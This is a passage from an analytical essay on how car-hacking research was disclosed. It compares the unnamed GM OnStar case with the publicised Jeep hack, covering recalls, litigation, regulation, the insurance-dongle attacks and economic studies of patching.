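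| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| January 2017 | 1,391,145 | 98% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

By July 2017, all but about 19,000 of the recalled vehicles were counted as completed. That count includes vehicles that needed no repair on inspection and vehicles returned to inventory. The reports also do not show how the company counted owners who installed the software at home, or why the total jumped by 225,000 in the autumn of 2016, a year after the recall began. Even with some overcounting, far more than half of the owners probably received the fix.

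NHTSA investigated whether the remedy worked and whether other vehicles had the same flaw. *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004*, a reprint of the agency's summary, lists 30 complaints from people who suspected hacking, 26 of which arrived after the magazine story. Most were about the radio, navigation or air conditioning. Three drivers reported engine stalls and one reported sudden acceleration, but none reported the steering and braking effects that Miller and Valasek had demonstrated. NHTSA confirmed no hacking in any of these cases and concluded that the work by Sprint and Fiat Chrysler appeared to have removed the vulnerabilities.

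### The owners' lawsuit

In 2015, four owners sued Fiat Chrysler and Harman in *Flynn v. FCA* on behalf of everyone who had bought or leased an affected vehicle. They argued that they would have paid less for their cars if they had known about the weakness. They did not claim that anyone had hacked their cars.

The case at first went badly for Fiat Chrysler. A federal court in Illinois allowed the owners to sue as a group, and the appeals court refused to intervene. The company then asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the owners had suffered no harm because there had been no real attack. The Court declined, as the Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Declines Connected Vehicle Lawsuit* recounts. By then, the case covered three groups with more than 220,000 members, according to Brower and Reviglio's *Federal Court Stalls Plaintiff Class Actions in Jeep Hacking Case* (2020).

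In March 2020 the trial judge dismissed the suit because the owners lacked standing, which requires a person suing in federal court to show a concrete injury. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. Justia's *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022) explains that a plausible allegation of overpayment was enough at the start, but the owners had to prove it after both sides had gathered evidence, and they offered no proof.

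A similar suit by car owners against Toyota, Ford and GM also failed, in 2015, and an appeals court upheld that result in 2017, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2019). Naming the Jeep and showing it under attack did not win its owners compensation in court, though it did lead to seven years of litigation for Fiat Chrysler.

### Security staff and the regulator's new division

The case that the university papers had an effect is much stronger for changes inside companies and agencies. In *Allen School and UCSD teams earn Test of Time award*, White says the work prompted carmakers including GM to hire whole security teams and led to the creation of NHTSA's Electronic Systems Safety Research Division. White was writing for one of the universities behind the papers, so both claims need checking against GM's and NHTSA's own statements.

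GM supported the first claim before the Jeep demonstration. In February 2015, a spokeswoman told Fox News that GM's work with DARPA and academic research had helped it to "better understand how hackers may look at vehicles" and to improve its designs. GM had also created Massimilla's post in September 2014. A company facing bad publicity has reason to sound grateful to researchers, but the Jeep demonstration could not have caused these changes because they came before it.

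The papers also had influence through DARPA. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme aimed to build vehicle software that could resist attack, and GM worked with the agency on the project behind the *60 Minutes* demonstration. In *DARPA OnStar Vulnerability Analysis*, Davis (2015) judged that the televised attack most likely came from the 2010 academic research, which DARPA had cited. *Secure Automotive Software* (2017), by Pike, Sharp and colleagues who worked on the programme, describes tools that produced a drone free of the usual software flaws. Boeing later used the tools on a helicopter.

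It is less certain that the car-hacking papers led NHTSA to create its division. The agency did so in January 2012, five months after the second paper, so the timing is consistent with that explanation. But *An Overview of NHTSA's Electronics Reliability and Cybersecurity Research Programs*, by NHTSA staff members Carter, Freeman and Hatipoglu, says that a National Research Council study and "other internal deliberations" informed the decision. It does not mention the car-hacking papers as a reason.

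Both accounts could be right. The university team had written an early version of its second paper for the National Academy of Sciences committee on unintended acceleration, which also produced the study, so the team may have influenced NHTSA through that committee. However, the five challenges that Carter and colleagues list from the study concern matters such as complex software, driver behaviour and electromagnetic interference, not deliberate attack. The papers were probably one influence on the division, but White's account gives them too much credit.

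NHTSA's public statements also show that the agency had absorbed little of the second paper's message. According to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA investigating vehicle cybersecurity risks*, the agency's head, David Strickland, asked for $2 million for cybersecurity research in the 2014 budget but said that an attacker would need physical access to a vehicle to take control of it. The university team had disproved this in 2011.

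In October 2014, NHTSA repeated a weaker version of this claim in its *Request for Comment on Automotive Electronic Control Systems Safety and Security*. It cited both university papers and wrote that every documented demonstration had required "some form of long-term physical access to the vehicle". The researchers had needed such access to prepare the telephone attack, but not to carry it out. Fiat Chrysler relied on the same ambiguity in July 2015, when it wrote in its recall report that exploiting the Jeep's flaw had required physical access to a vehicle.

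The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, offers a more independent view. For *Vehicle Cybersecurity* (2016), GAO interviewed 32 carmakers, suppliers, security companies and experts, many of them during 2015. Some said that until very recently certain companies, mainly automakers, had been reluctant to accept that attacks on cars were a real threat. This is hard to reconcile with Savage's statement that attitudes changed "remarkably quickly" after 2010. He may have been describing the companies he worked with while others lagged, and GAO did find this kind of variation between companies.

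NHTSA's effort was also small. In fiscal year 2015, it spent $2.5 million of its $29 million vehicle safety research budget on electronics and cybersecurity. In July 2015, it had five full-time staff for cybersecurity, automation and electronics together.

A company that took the 2010 paper seriously at once would still have had little to show in its cars before 2015. GAO's interviewees said that carmakers design a vehicle about five years before building it, and that most security technologies cannot be added to existing cars. Koscher said in 2020 that lessons from the work were only then appearing in new cars, according to UC San Diego. On that schedule, work on some of the improvements that followed the Jeep recall must have begun before it.

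### Standards and law before and after the Jeep

The dates of the industry-wide measures show how much was already in progress when the Jeep story appeared.

| Measure | State in July 2015 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal study of whether car electronics need safety standards | Ordered by Congress in July 2012 | NHTSA expected no decision before 2018 |
| Engineering guidebook, SAE J3061 | Two task forces at work since 2012 | Issued in January 2016 |
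| Auto-ISAC, for sharing information on threats | Planned; NHTSA had studied the idea in 2014 | Operating by the end of 2015 |
| SPY Car bill | Introduced on the day of the story | Never passed |
| Public channels for reporting flaws | Tesla had one | GM opened one in January 2016, Fiat Chrysler in July 2016 |
| NHTSA guidance on good practice | Background reports out since October 2014 | Issued in October 2016, revised in 2022 |
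| International engineering standard, ISO/SAE 21434 | German carmakers already working on an ISO standard | Published in August 2021 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Not yet begun | Adopted in June 2020 |

Representatives of US automakers led the SAE task forces, which is the best evidence that the industry as a whole responded to the early research. Pike and colleagues list the university attacks among the motives for the SAE guidebook and for NHTSA's 2016 guidance, along with other security concerns and general problems in car software, but do not say how much each contributed. Work on the guidebook began three years before the Jeep recall, so the recall cannot have prompted it, though it may have sped up its completion.

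Two trade associations were already setting up the Auto-ISAC before the recall, and NHTSA had written to carmakers' executives urging them to create one. At first only automakers could join, so that competitors could learn to trust one another before suppliers came in.

Senators introduced the SPY Car bill on the same day the Jeep demonstration became public, too soon for the bill to have been a response. Markey's staff had been working on the subject for some time, and in February 2015 he had published a report that described carmakers' security measures as inconsistent and haphazard. The bill would have required binding security standards and a rating for each new car, displayed to buyers. The senators introduced it again in 2017 and 2019, but Congress never passed it.

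Remote updates and disclosure programmes are more plausibly effects of the Jeep demonstration. When GAO did its interviews, only a few carmakers could update cars over the air, and only Tesla could update every system that way. In January 2016 Savage said that every manufacturer either had remote updates or would soon announce them, because "the cost of not having it is too great", according to UC San Diego's *Stefan Savage Addresses Auto Security Vulnerabilities at USENIX Enigma Conference*. He did not name the Jeep, but the recall had just shown the industry the expense of mailing USB sticks to the owners of 1.4 million vehicles. GM and Fiat Chrysler both opened formal channels for outside researchers within a year of the recall, though GM's troubles with OnStar could explain its decision equally well.

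The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. The guidance that U.S. DOT, NHTSA's parent department, announced in 2016 recommends layered protection, attention from senior managers, and planning for a vehicle's whole life. Neither that guidance nor its 2022 revision is binding. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a binding rule on connected cars, which bans certain software with links to China or Russia starting with the 2027 model year, and certain hardware starting with the 2030 model year. The rule restricts who may supply the technology but sets no general standard for how well automakers must secure it.

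Other governments went further. UN Regulation 155 bars a carmaker from selling a vehicle until it shows that it manages security risks throughout the vehicle's life. The European Union applied the regulation to new vehicle types in July 2022 and to all new vehicles in July 2024. China's mandatory standard, GB 44495, took effect for new types in January 2026. These rules arrived at least ten years after the first university paper and five after the Jeep demonstration, so many other developments could have contributed, including the spread of connected and self-driving cars.

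### Which outcomes differed

The Jeep demonstration did move automakers more when it came to repairs, but publicity explains only part of the difference. GM took about four and a half years from the researchers' private notice to the start of its successful update. Fiat Chrysler took nine months from its first notice to its patch, which it released before the story appeared. Something else had already made Fiat Chrysler faster, such as an easier repair, knowing since March that the researchers would speak in August, or five years of growing concern across the industry. The story then led to a network block within two days, a recall within three, and public records of how many cars the company repaired.

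The premise that the 2010–2011 papers moved automakers less than the Jeep demonstration is wrong about change inside GM, which had a security chief and was sending out its update before the Jeep hack became public. There is less evidence for Fiat Chrysler, but its reporting programme came after the recall.

The early papers probably influenced shared standards more than the Jeep demonstration did, since the main American standards projects began in 2012. The Jeep demonstration may have sped those projects up, but nobody has measured by how much. Neither the papers nor the demonstration had much effect on United States law, and the most direct legislative response failed three times.

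## Withholding the maker's name

GM learned of the OnStar flaw in 2010 and took about four and a half years to begin an update that worked. For nearly all of that time, the public did not know the flaw was in a GM car. Supporters of naming argue that GM could move slowly because nobody outside was pressing it. The researchers came to accept much of this argument, but the evidence that naming GM would by itself have sped up the fix is fairly weak.

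### What a name lets people do

A driver who reads that researchers have taken over "a sedan" can't act on that information. If the report names the car, drivers can check whether they own one and ask the maker for a repair. Reporters can ask the company when the repair will come and publish any refusal to answer. The company also has to consider that buyers might choose another car, investors might sell their shares and owners might sue, as four Fiat Chrysler owners did in 2015. Once the company announces a repair, anyone with the right skills can test it.

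GM went through several of these steps in July 2015 over a different flaw in the same service. On 30 July, the hacker Samy Kamkar posted a video about GM's RemoteLink phone app. He could locate, unlock and start cars by intercepting the app's communications with OnStar, according to Insurance Journal's *Hacker Claims to Open GM’s OnStar App, Start Engine Remotely* (2015). He advised drivers to stop using the app, so owners could protect themselves without waiting for GM. A GM spokeswoman told Fortune (2015) that the company's security staff had reviewed the problem. GM announced that it had fixed the flaw, but Kamkar told SC Magazine that his attack still worked that same afternoon.

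GM later said it made this repair within two days of the alert, according to the policy blog emptywheel (*Another Reason GM May Have Come Around to CISA*, 2015). SC Magazine reported that Kamkar had told GM the week before. Even by that longer timeline, GM took less than two weeks.

The RemoteLink case involved the same company and service as the Impala case, but this time the public knew the company's name. However, a phone app is far easier to update than a car, and GM had by then hired security staff and seen Fiat Chrysler recall 1.4 million vehicles the week before. The case is better evidence that naming the maker helps outsiders check its fixes. GM said it had finished the fix, an outsider tested that claim within hours, and the public heard the result. When GM's network block failed to protect the Impala in 2011, hardly anyone outside GM and the university team could have noticed.

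Naming the maker might also have helped owners, since an Impala owner who knew about the flaw could have asked a dealer for a newer version of OnStar.

GM and NHTSA, which were responsible for acting on the findings, both knew about them in 2010 even though the public didn't know the maker's name. The researchers took GM's representatives through their methods and results. GM's staff were doubtful at first. Savage recalled them insisting that there was "no way to make the brake controller turn off the brakes", according to UC San Diego. That disbelief could have delayed GM by weeks or months, but it can't explain a delay of four years, because by 2011 GM believed the researchers enough to try blocking the attack. If anonymity slowed GM down, it did so by sparing the company outside pressure.

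### How well the papers hid the car

The 2011 paper described the car as a "moderately priced late model sedan" but included other clues to its maker. Checkoway and colleagues reported how many cars of that model the maker had built that year and said that each had fewer than 30 control units. They also named Airbiquity, which supplied the modem software in the telematics unit. A reader who knew Airbiquity's customers could have considerably narrowed the list of possible makers. Press reports, such as Computerwoche's *With hacking, music can take control of your car*, added the model year but did not name the make.

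Specialists came close to identifying the car. In August 2015 Valasek and Miller wrote that it was "believed to be a 2009 Chevy Malibu", which was the wrong model but the right year and manufacturer. An attacker would not have needed to know much more, because millions of GM cars shared the flaw.

Their mistake is odd, because GM had identified the car as an Impala six months earlier. The car blog Jalopnik had also recognised it on *60 Minutes*, despite the tape over its logos, as emptywheel noted. If two such interested readers missed this, most Impala owners probably did too. GM got far less attention for confirming the name in February than Fiat Chrysler got in July, so the name was public without putting much pressure on GM.

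The secrecy therefore kept the manufacturer's name from owners and legislators, who had the least use for an exploit, but not from two capable hackers, who guessed it correctly. Techdirt's *It Only Took GM Five Years To Patch Dangerous Vulnerability* made a similar complaint, arguing that the car was probably easy to guess and that any hacker or intelligence agency could have used the flaw for half a decade. There is no public evidence that anyone did, so the harm to owners was a risk they did not know about.

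Emptywheel also suggests that GM hurried its update in November 2014 partly because a recognisable Impala was about to appear on television. This is possible, since GM was working with DARPA on the project behind the broadcast, and it would mean that GM acted when its anonymity was about to end. But GM has never connected the two events, and it was under pressure over other safety defects at the time.

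### Why the team withheld the name

Kohno told UC San Diego that the researchers withheld GM's name because the weakness was "an industry-wide issue and not specific to a particular manufacturer". Naming GM might have misled the public into thinking other companies' cars were safe. The researchers had tested only one model, but they had good grounds for this view because they had traced most of the flaws to the industry-wide practice of buying software from many suppliers. Later attacks on a Toyota, a Ford and a Jeep showed that other companies' cars were vulnerable too.

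But researchers can name the one car they have broken into even when the weakness is widespread. In 2011 there was a working exploit for the Impala, but only good reason to suspect that Toyotas were vulnerable too. Researchers can also name a company and warn readers about its competitors in the same sentence. Savage did this in January 2016, when he discussed the GM hack openly and stressed that it did not mean GM's cars were worse than anyone else's, according to TIME's *Security Experts Say That Hacking Cars Is Easy* (2016).

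More practically, Koscher said the team had not gone public because it felt the industry was not ready to issue a quick fix (Softpedia, 2015). This seems to me the best argument for anonymity in 2010, because publicity is most useful when the company can respond to it. If the company has no way to repair its cars, attackers learn where to look and owners can do little except worry. According to TIME, Savage said that GM "didn't have anyone to deal with cyber security" at the time and that it later built a team of 100.

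The argument gets weaker each year, because a company that lacks engineers can hire them, and outside pressure can help persuade executives to pay for them. The team also gave differing accounts of the repairs. *Fast and Vulnerable*, an August 2015 paper on plug-in car devices by Foster, Prudhomme and two of the team, Koscher and Savage, called working with carmakers on the earlier flaws "relatively straightforward", because carmakers could update their units during scheduled maintenance and change the service they ran. A month later, the public learned that GM had needed almost five years to complete the repairs, and the researchers explained that carmakers had lacked the means to fix software.

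Both descriptions could be partly true, since a simple repair can still take a long time. Checkoway and colleagues had also written in 2011 that many of the flaws "have or will soon be addressed", more than three years before GM's successful update. Readers could not test either statement because they did not know which company to ask, so withholding the name protected both GM and the researchers' optimism from scrutiny.

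The team also believed that discretion made GM easier to work with. The University of Washington said that not naming the company, and the researchers' patience in explaining their work, helped steer the talks "in a positive direction". Kohno added that academics had no product to sell and did not compete with GM. GM later built a security organisation, which supports this view, but nobody knows whether it would have refused to cooperate if the team had named it. Fiat Chrysler objected loudly to Miller and Valasek's disclosure but still opened a reporting programme for outside researchers a year later.

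Another argument for withholding the name is that it makes an attacker's work harder. The researchers took a similar precaution in a 2015 paper by Foster and colleagues, which changed the name of one file so that unskilled attackers could not simply copy the method while repairs were under way. For the Impala, the missing technical details were probably a greater obstacle than the missing name, because a 2009 GM car was easy to find but its modem's code was hard to work out.

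### How Koscher and Savage changed their minds

By September 2015, Koscher had come to believe that carmakers would fix problems promptly only if researchers went public, according to Softpedia. Savage said he would reconsider shielding GM if he did the research again, emptywheel reported. Both remarks come from the same magazine interview, given just after the Jeep recall, when the case for publicity looked especially strong.

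According to TIME, the team argued at a conference the following January that security experts must keep making flaws public if the industry fails to deal with them. Under this approach, a company would get a private warning first and lose its anonymity if it did nothing. This is a smaller change than Koscher's remark suggests, and it fits with the University of Washington's 2021 account, which still presents the original discretion as a success.

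Under such a rule, the team in the Impala case could have told GM in 2010, kept quiet while GM tried its network block in 2011, and named the car when the block failed. Owners would have learned of the flaw about three years before GM started its update.

### The plug-in insurance devices

The paper on plug-in devices provides a rough test of the effect of naming companies. Two of its four authors, Koscher and Savage, had worked on the Impala. They again presented at an academic meeting, a USENIX workshop in August 2015, but this time they named the companies.

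Some insurers charge by the mile or give discounts for careful driving, and they collect driving data with a small device that plugs into the OBD-II port. Foster and colleagues bought one made by Mobile Devices on eBay. Metromile, a per-mile insurer, used the same type for its customers, including some Uber drivers. The device had its own cellular connection and could send messages on the car's CAN bus.

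The team removed the device's memory chip, read its contents and found a private key that gave full control of the device. The same key worked on several other devices from the same maker, including ones in commercial use. The cellular carriers for the tested devices happened to block direct connections from the internet, so the team used text messages instead. A text could make the device download new software from any server the sender chose. The device didn't verify the server or the software, so the team could install its own program in about a minute.

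UC San Diego's *Fast and Vulnerable* (2015) describes an attack on a Corvette that a volunteer was driving at low speed. The researchers turned on the wipers, applied the brakes and disabled the brakes, though they could disable them only at speeds up to about 5 mph. They also searched public internet records and found about 1,500 to 3,000 addresses that appeared to belong to the kind of device used in the attack, most of them in Spain.

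Foster and colleagues told Mobile Devices, Metromile and Uber before they published. All three were supportive and indicated that repairs were coming or already done. Metromile planned to switch off text messages on its devices. According to UC San Diego, the company had told Savage by 12 August that all its units were updated over the air.

Neither account gives the date of the first warning, so it is unclear exactly how fast Metromile responded. The paper describes Metromile's repair as still planned, and its final version dates from 21 July or later, because it cites the Jeep story of that date. If the team kept that passage up to date, Metromile went from plan to finished repair in about three weeks. Savage was repeating Metromile's own claim that every unit was safe.

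Mobile Devices responded less well. It said newer software had already fixed many of the flaws, but the researchers did not find that software on recent devices they tested. It also said the attack should not work on devices in normal use because customers should have switched off the vulnerable functions, but the researchers had found them switched on in several such devices. UC San Diego reported that Mobile Devices then issued another update, but the company still relied on customers to install it.

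The paper named both Mobile Devices and Metromile, and the press repeated the names. The Register's *TXT message leaves Corvette wrecked* (2015) identified both companies and Uber near the top, and UC San Diego listed Fox News, CBS News and the Washington Post among the outlets that covered the work. Yet only Metromile could say it had repaired every device. It controlled its own devices and could update them remotely, while Mobile Devices had sold its products to many other businesses. Since both companies had the same publicity, the difference came from control over the devices.

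The same difficulty affects the comparison with GM and Fiat Chrysler.

| Flaw | When the public learned the name | Remote updates | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnStar in the Impala | February 2015, after the update had begun | Not part of the original design | About four and a half years to the start of a working update |
| Head unit in the Jeep | July 2015, five days after the patch | None, though Sprint could block the attack | Nine months to a patch |
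| GM's RemoteLink app | July 2015, at about the time of the repair | Yes, through the phone | Less than two weeks |
| Metromile's plug-in devices | August 2015, at about the time of the repair | Yes | Perhaps three weeks from plan to completion |

The two fastest repairs were to products that the companies could update remotely, and both came in the summer of 2015, when every company connected with cars had reason to fear what had happened to Fiat Chrysler. None of the four repairs began because of a news story that named the company. If naming helped, it probably did so in advance, because the companies expected publicity. Fiat Chrysler had known since March that Miller and Valasek would speak in August. GM did not expect publicity in 2010 because the team had promised discretion.

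### What studies of software companies found

Software companies patch thousands of flaws, enough for economists to measure the effect of disclosure, whereas four car cases are too few. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from the CERT Coordination Center and from SecurityFocus, a public source of information on flaws. They estimated that once a flaw became public, the chance that the vendor would release a patch at any given moment rose to nearly two and a half times its earlier level. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and moved more slowly when the disclosure did not come from CERT, so who publishes a flaw seems to matter.

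If a vendor has a 10 per cent chance each month of patching a secret flaw, the patch will take ten months on average. If disclosure raises the chance to 25 per cent, the average falls to four months. The same ratio would cut GM's 54 months to about 22, which would have been a large benefit to owners but still more than twice Fiat Chrysler's nine months. This is only an illustration, because a software company can send customers a patch over the internet and GM could not easily do so.

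The estimate has other limits. The disclosed flaws were not chosen at random, so they may differ from secret ones in ways that also affect the speed of repair. CERT also normally publishes after 45 days. Unlike GM, many vendors in the study therefore faced a deadline even while their flaws were secret, so the study may understate the effect of moving from indefinite secrecy to publication.

The study also can't isolate the effect of naming the maker, because a public notice of a software flaw gives the vendor, the product and some description of the problem together. Its results therefore support disclosing all three, and the university team had already disclosed part of this information when it described its attacks in general terms.

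Share prices provide more direct evidence about the effect of naming a company, since investors can punish only a company they can identify. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) compared vendors' share prices after such announcements with the prices expected from general market movements. Vendors lost about 0.6 per cent of their value on average. The loss was greater when the flaw was severe, when the vendor was small or had strong competitors, and when no patch was ready.

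For a company worth $50 billion, a loss of 0.6 per cent is $300 million, enough to get an executive's attention. But share prices often move that much in an ordinary week, and the study measures only the immediate reaction. The finding about patches is the most relevant to GM, because a company that expects to be named publicly has a financial reason to finish the repair first, and GM did not have that reason in 2010.

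A study of flaws shared by several software vendors bears on Kohno's point about the whole industry. In *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found that vendors patched faster when others had the same flaw to fix. If carmakers behave the same way, an industry-wide weakness is a reason to test and name several makers at once. The university team could not have done this cheaply in 2010, because it had spent its money and effort on two cars of one model.

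Disclosure also carries risks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared full disclosure of security flaws with disclosure through more limited channels. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner and spread to more targets, although the total volume of attacks did not change. Vendors' names normally become public in both cases, so the extra danger probably comes from the early release of technical detail.

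Researchers can name a company without explaining how to attack its product. A team at UC San Diego did this with anti-theft systems that dealers install in cars, according to Claims Journal's *2M Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers at Higher Theft Risk* (2026). The team estimated that at least 2.2 million vehicles were vulnerable, but did not reveal how it had analysed the systems, so that thieves could not repeat the work. The public learned the names of two suppliers, Acrisure and Rockledge. Rockledge had not replied to the researchers when the story appeared, but its customers knew which company to contact.

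## Academic venue, withheld details and a publication date

People who blame the academic venue for the weak response to the university papers may mean that too few people heard of the results, that the researchers published too little of their method, or that the carmaker had no deadline to act. There is little evidence that too few people heard of the results. The lack of detail mattered in some ways, and the lack of a deadline probably mattered a good deal.

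### Who heard about the university papers

Reporters covered the 2010 paper before the team presented it at the conference on 19 May. The Register and Popular Science ran stories on 14 May and BBC News on 17 May, according to the reference list in Checkoway and colleagues. The New York Times ran the headline "Cars' Computer Systems Called at Risk to Hackers", according to the Center for Networked Systems' *CNS Researchers Identify Potential Network Security Risks of Modern Automobiles*. The University of Washington also lists articles in Technology Review and PC World. Carmakers' staff would have found it hard to miss all of this coverage.

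On 4 March 2011, five months before they published the remote attacks, Kohno and Savage also briefed the National Academy of Sciences committee on unintended acceleration, which was preparing recommendations for NHTSA. The committee's report, *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, describes the university work in a two-page box. The box covers the wired attacks on brakes, engine and lights, then presents the remote routes as ways to "cause similar outcomes". The committee therefore understood that the two sets of results were connected, a point that Checkoway and colleagues also make in the 2011 paper.

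The committee added a real case that the researchers had not mentioned. In early 2010, a former car dealership employee allegedly used a remote system, installed in case of repossession, to disable the starters of about 100 customers' cars and set off their horns. The committee said the results could have been much worse if the attack had reached the brakes of moving cars.

One of the chapter's five findings lists unauthorised access to vehicle control systems among the new safety challenges, and the National Academies repeated the point about cybersecurity in the report's opening summary. This makes it more likely that the university team influenced NHTSA's decision to create its electronics division. But the agency's head kept saying that an attacker would need physical access, so the warning had only a partial effect.

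The Jeep story reached many more car owners, but few of them complained formally. Of the 30 reports of suspected hacking that NHTSA later reviewed, 26 came after the story, or about one for every 54,000 recalled vehicles. FCA US had recorded none by 23 July, the day it decided on a recall. Owners' complaints therefore can't have forced that decision, although the company may have feared they were coming.

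NHTSA pressed for a recall over the Jeep flaw but not over the OnStar flaw, which it had known about since 2010, so the size of the audience explains little of the difference. Koscher gave more weight to public attention. In December 2015, he and Foster wrote that they hoped the recent media coverage would lead carmakers to spend more on security.

### The brake-line objection

The early coverage also spread the objection that an attacker with access to a car could simply cut its brake lines. Checkoway and colleagues cite the BBC, Popular Science and Register stories as examples.

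The objection has some force, because if an attacker can already disable the brakes with a pair of pliers, a laptop adds little to the danger. Carmakers had designed cars on the same reasoning. Checkoway and colleagues explain that carmakers had never needed to plan for outside attackers, because anyone close enough to alter a car's systems could also damage it by hand.

A wired attack still has an advantage over cutting a brake line, because a program planted in a control unit can wait for a particular speed, time or place. A cut line starts to leak at once and leaves visible damage. That difference would matter to anyone who wanted a crash to look like an accident.

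The 2011 paper answered the objection with attacks that didn't require plugging anything into the car. But its authors called the idea of terrorists disabling the brakes of many cars at once "highly speculative", and worked through examples of theft and spying instead. A thief could infect thousands of cars, have each one report its location and identification number, and then sell other thieves the service of unlocking the valuable ones. A spy interested in Google's executives could look for expensive cars in the company's car park at 10 a.m. and see where the same cars were at 7 p.m.

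The paper's examples, car theft and spying, were sensible because both already happen. But they gave a safety regulator less to act on, because recall law concerns unreasonable risks to safety, and neither a stolen car nor a recorded conversation fits that description well. A reader who wanted to treat the telephone attack as a police matter could find support in the paper.

Carmakers used the physical-access objection again in 2013, after Miller and Valasek published their wired attacks on a Toyota and a Ford. Toyota replied that the whole industry was focused on preventing hacking "from a remote wireless device outside of the vehicle", according to Valasek and Miller, and added, "We believe our systems are robust and secure."

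Toyota could say this because nobody had publicly broken into a Toyota from outside. The 2011 paper showed remote entry into only one unnamed car, so a critic of Toyota had to combine that result with dangerous control of another company's car. Toyota could accept both results and still deny that they applied together to any car it sold.

Valasek and Miller write that they targeted the Jeep partly because carmakers had made resistance to remote attack "a point of pride". They bought the car from a dealer, left it unaltered, broke in from a distance and then controlled its steering and brakes. Fiat Chrysler still wrote in its recall report that the attack had required physical access, but that argument was no longer enough to avoid a recall. An academic paper could have answered the same objection by showing remote entry and physical control together in a car that readers could identify.

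### What each team published

Miller's complaint that the academics released no details is overstated. The 2011 paper names the telematics unit's software modem and explains that it sent data at 400 bits a second using tones around 700 hertz. It also gives the packet structure and the size of the message that caused the overflow, and describes the fault in the identity check. The team withheld what others would need to repeat the attack quickly.

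| | University team, 2010–2011 | Miller and Valasek, 2013 | Valasek and Miller, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make and model | Withheld | Published | Published |
| Way in from outside | Described, without a working exploit | None attempted | Described step by step |
| Messages that control the brakes and engine | Withheld | Published | Published |
| Software | Withheld | Tools and source code | Extracts in the paper |

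IOActive's *Adventures in Automotive Networks and Control Units* (2013) states that its release contained all the technical information needed to reproduce the work, including source code and sample data. The 2015 paper is more than 90 pages long and includes the exact messages that stop the Jeep's engine, disable its brakes and turn its wheel.

Exact messages are of limited use because each model has its own. Foster and Koscher note that a message that unlocks one vehicle's boot may start another's windscreen wipers. The Impala's messages would have helped someone check the team's results on an Impala, but would have been little help with a Ford.

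Valasek and Miller report that many researchers have used the tools they released in 2013, and that NHTSA uses them for its own testing. Also in 2013, DARPA gave them a second grant to build a platform for studying car security without buying a car. Their openness therefore made it cheaper for other people to look for flaws, which the university papers did not do.

It is much harder to argue that publishing the details sped up repairs. The university team had privately explained its methods to GM, so gaps in the published papers could not have delayed GM's engineers. Fiat Chrysler also learned of the Jeep's flaws privately. In July 2015, Valasek and Miller sent advance copies of their paper to Fiat Chrysler, Harman, NHTSA and QNX, the supplier of the head unit's operating system.

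Other carmakers had to rely on what the university team published, and the 2011 paper gave them specific advice:

- Refuse Bluetooth pairing unless the driver has asked for it.
- Use incoming phone calls only to wake the car, and have the car call out for any data.
- Block connections from the car to arbitrary internet addresses, and react to repeated failed connections.
- Remove leftover programs and debugging information that would help an attacker.
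- Make sure that software updates are authentic before installing them.

A carmaker could follow all of this without seeing an exploit. The 2014 Jeep fell short on updates because the chip that sent messages to the brakes did not check where new software came from. Its head unit also had the open port.

Long design cycles may excuse the chip, but they are a poor excuse for the open port. An outside test found the port in one of Fiat Chrysler's own products in January 2014, and the company closed it on new cars within six months. The advice had been public for more than two years before that test, but it was general and based on another company's car, and it had not led Fiat Chrysler to look hard enough.

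Fiat Chrysler's recall came before the details were published, so publication did not cause it either. CERT/CC, the centre that catalogues software weaknesses, mentions the recall in its entry on the Jeep flaw but still describes "an unknown vulnerability" and relies on the magazine story for its account. Toyota and Ford had conceded nothing in 2013 when the pair published everything about their attacks. Fiat Chrysler may have acted because it expected the details to appear soon.

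The company objected that publishing instructions would help criminals. There is no sign that it did. NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2016 without confirming any of the hacking complaints, according to SC Magazine's *NHTSA closes investigation into Fiat Chrysler vehicle hack* (2016). But this is weak evidence that publication was safe, because Sprint had blocked the cellular route before the researchers spoke at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, on 5 August.

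NHTSA's closing summary, reprinted in *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004*, adds that a further block on 27 July dealt with the short-range wireless flaws, but Valasek and Miller write that an attacker near an unpatched car could still get in. Either way, a criminal who read the paper could no longer reach a Jeep from across the country. The case supports publishing a full method after the most dangerous route is closed, but it doesn't support publishing earlier.

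### Why the date changed the regulator's judgement

In their joint warning, the FBI and NHTSA list three reasons why NHTSA believed the Jeep flaw was an unreasonable risk to safety: an attacker could manipulate critical control systems, the number of vehicles at risk was "huge", and exploitation was likely because the researchers were scheduled to publish the bulk of their work.

The first two reasons also applied to GM's cars, since the telephone attack reached the network that controls the brakes and millions of cars had the same generation of OnStar. The third did not apply, because the team had no plan to release its exploit or name the car. By NHTSA's reasoning, the researchers' decision to withhold these details made the OnStar flaw look less urgent.

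This reasoning is partly sound, because a flaw is more dangerous when more people know how to use it, and publication would have given thousands of strangers much of the work needed for an attack. But it also rewards researchers for setting a publication date and gives a regulator grounds to wait when they don't. An attacker who finds the flaw independently won't announce it, so an agency that relies on publication dates will underestimate the risk of such an attack. Checkoway and colleagues wrote that much of their work came from a wish that carmakers would not repeat the computer industry's mistake of waiting for high-profile attacks before taking security seriously.

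NHTSA gave these reasons after the recall, so they may be a simplified version of what the agency discussed internally in July 2015. But they are consistent with Fiat Chrysler's statement that it contacted NHTSA after the researchers told it they planned to publicise the flaw at Black Hat (Claims Journal, 2015).

Fiat Chrysler, however, did not call NHTSA until 15 July 2015, about two months after the researchers reported the cellular route in May and three weeks before the talk. Carmakers must notify NHTSA within five days of discovering a flaw that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Fiat Chrysler has always denied that the Jeep flaw was a safety defect, which would mean the five days never began. In NHTSA's view, all three reasons already applied by the time of the May report.

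A company spokesman told Claims Journal in August that "the precise means of the demonstrated manipulation" had been unknown before July. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' three earlier notices, unless he meant that the company had not yet seen the full paper.

### What the deadline did and what the story did

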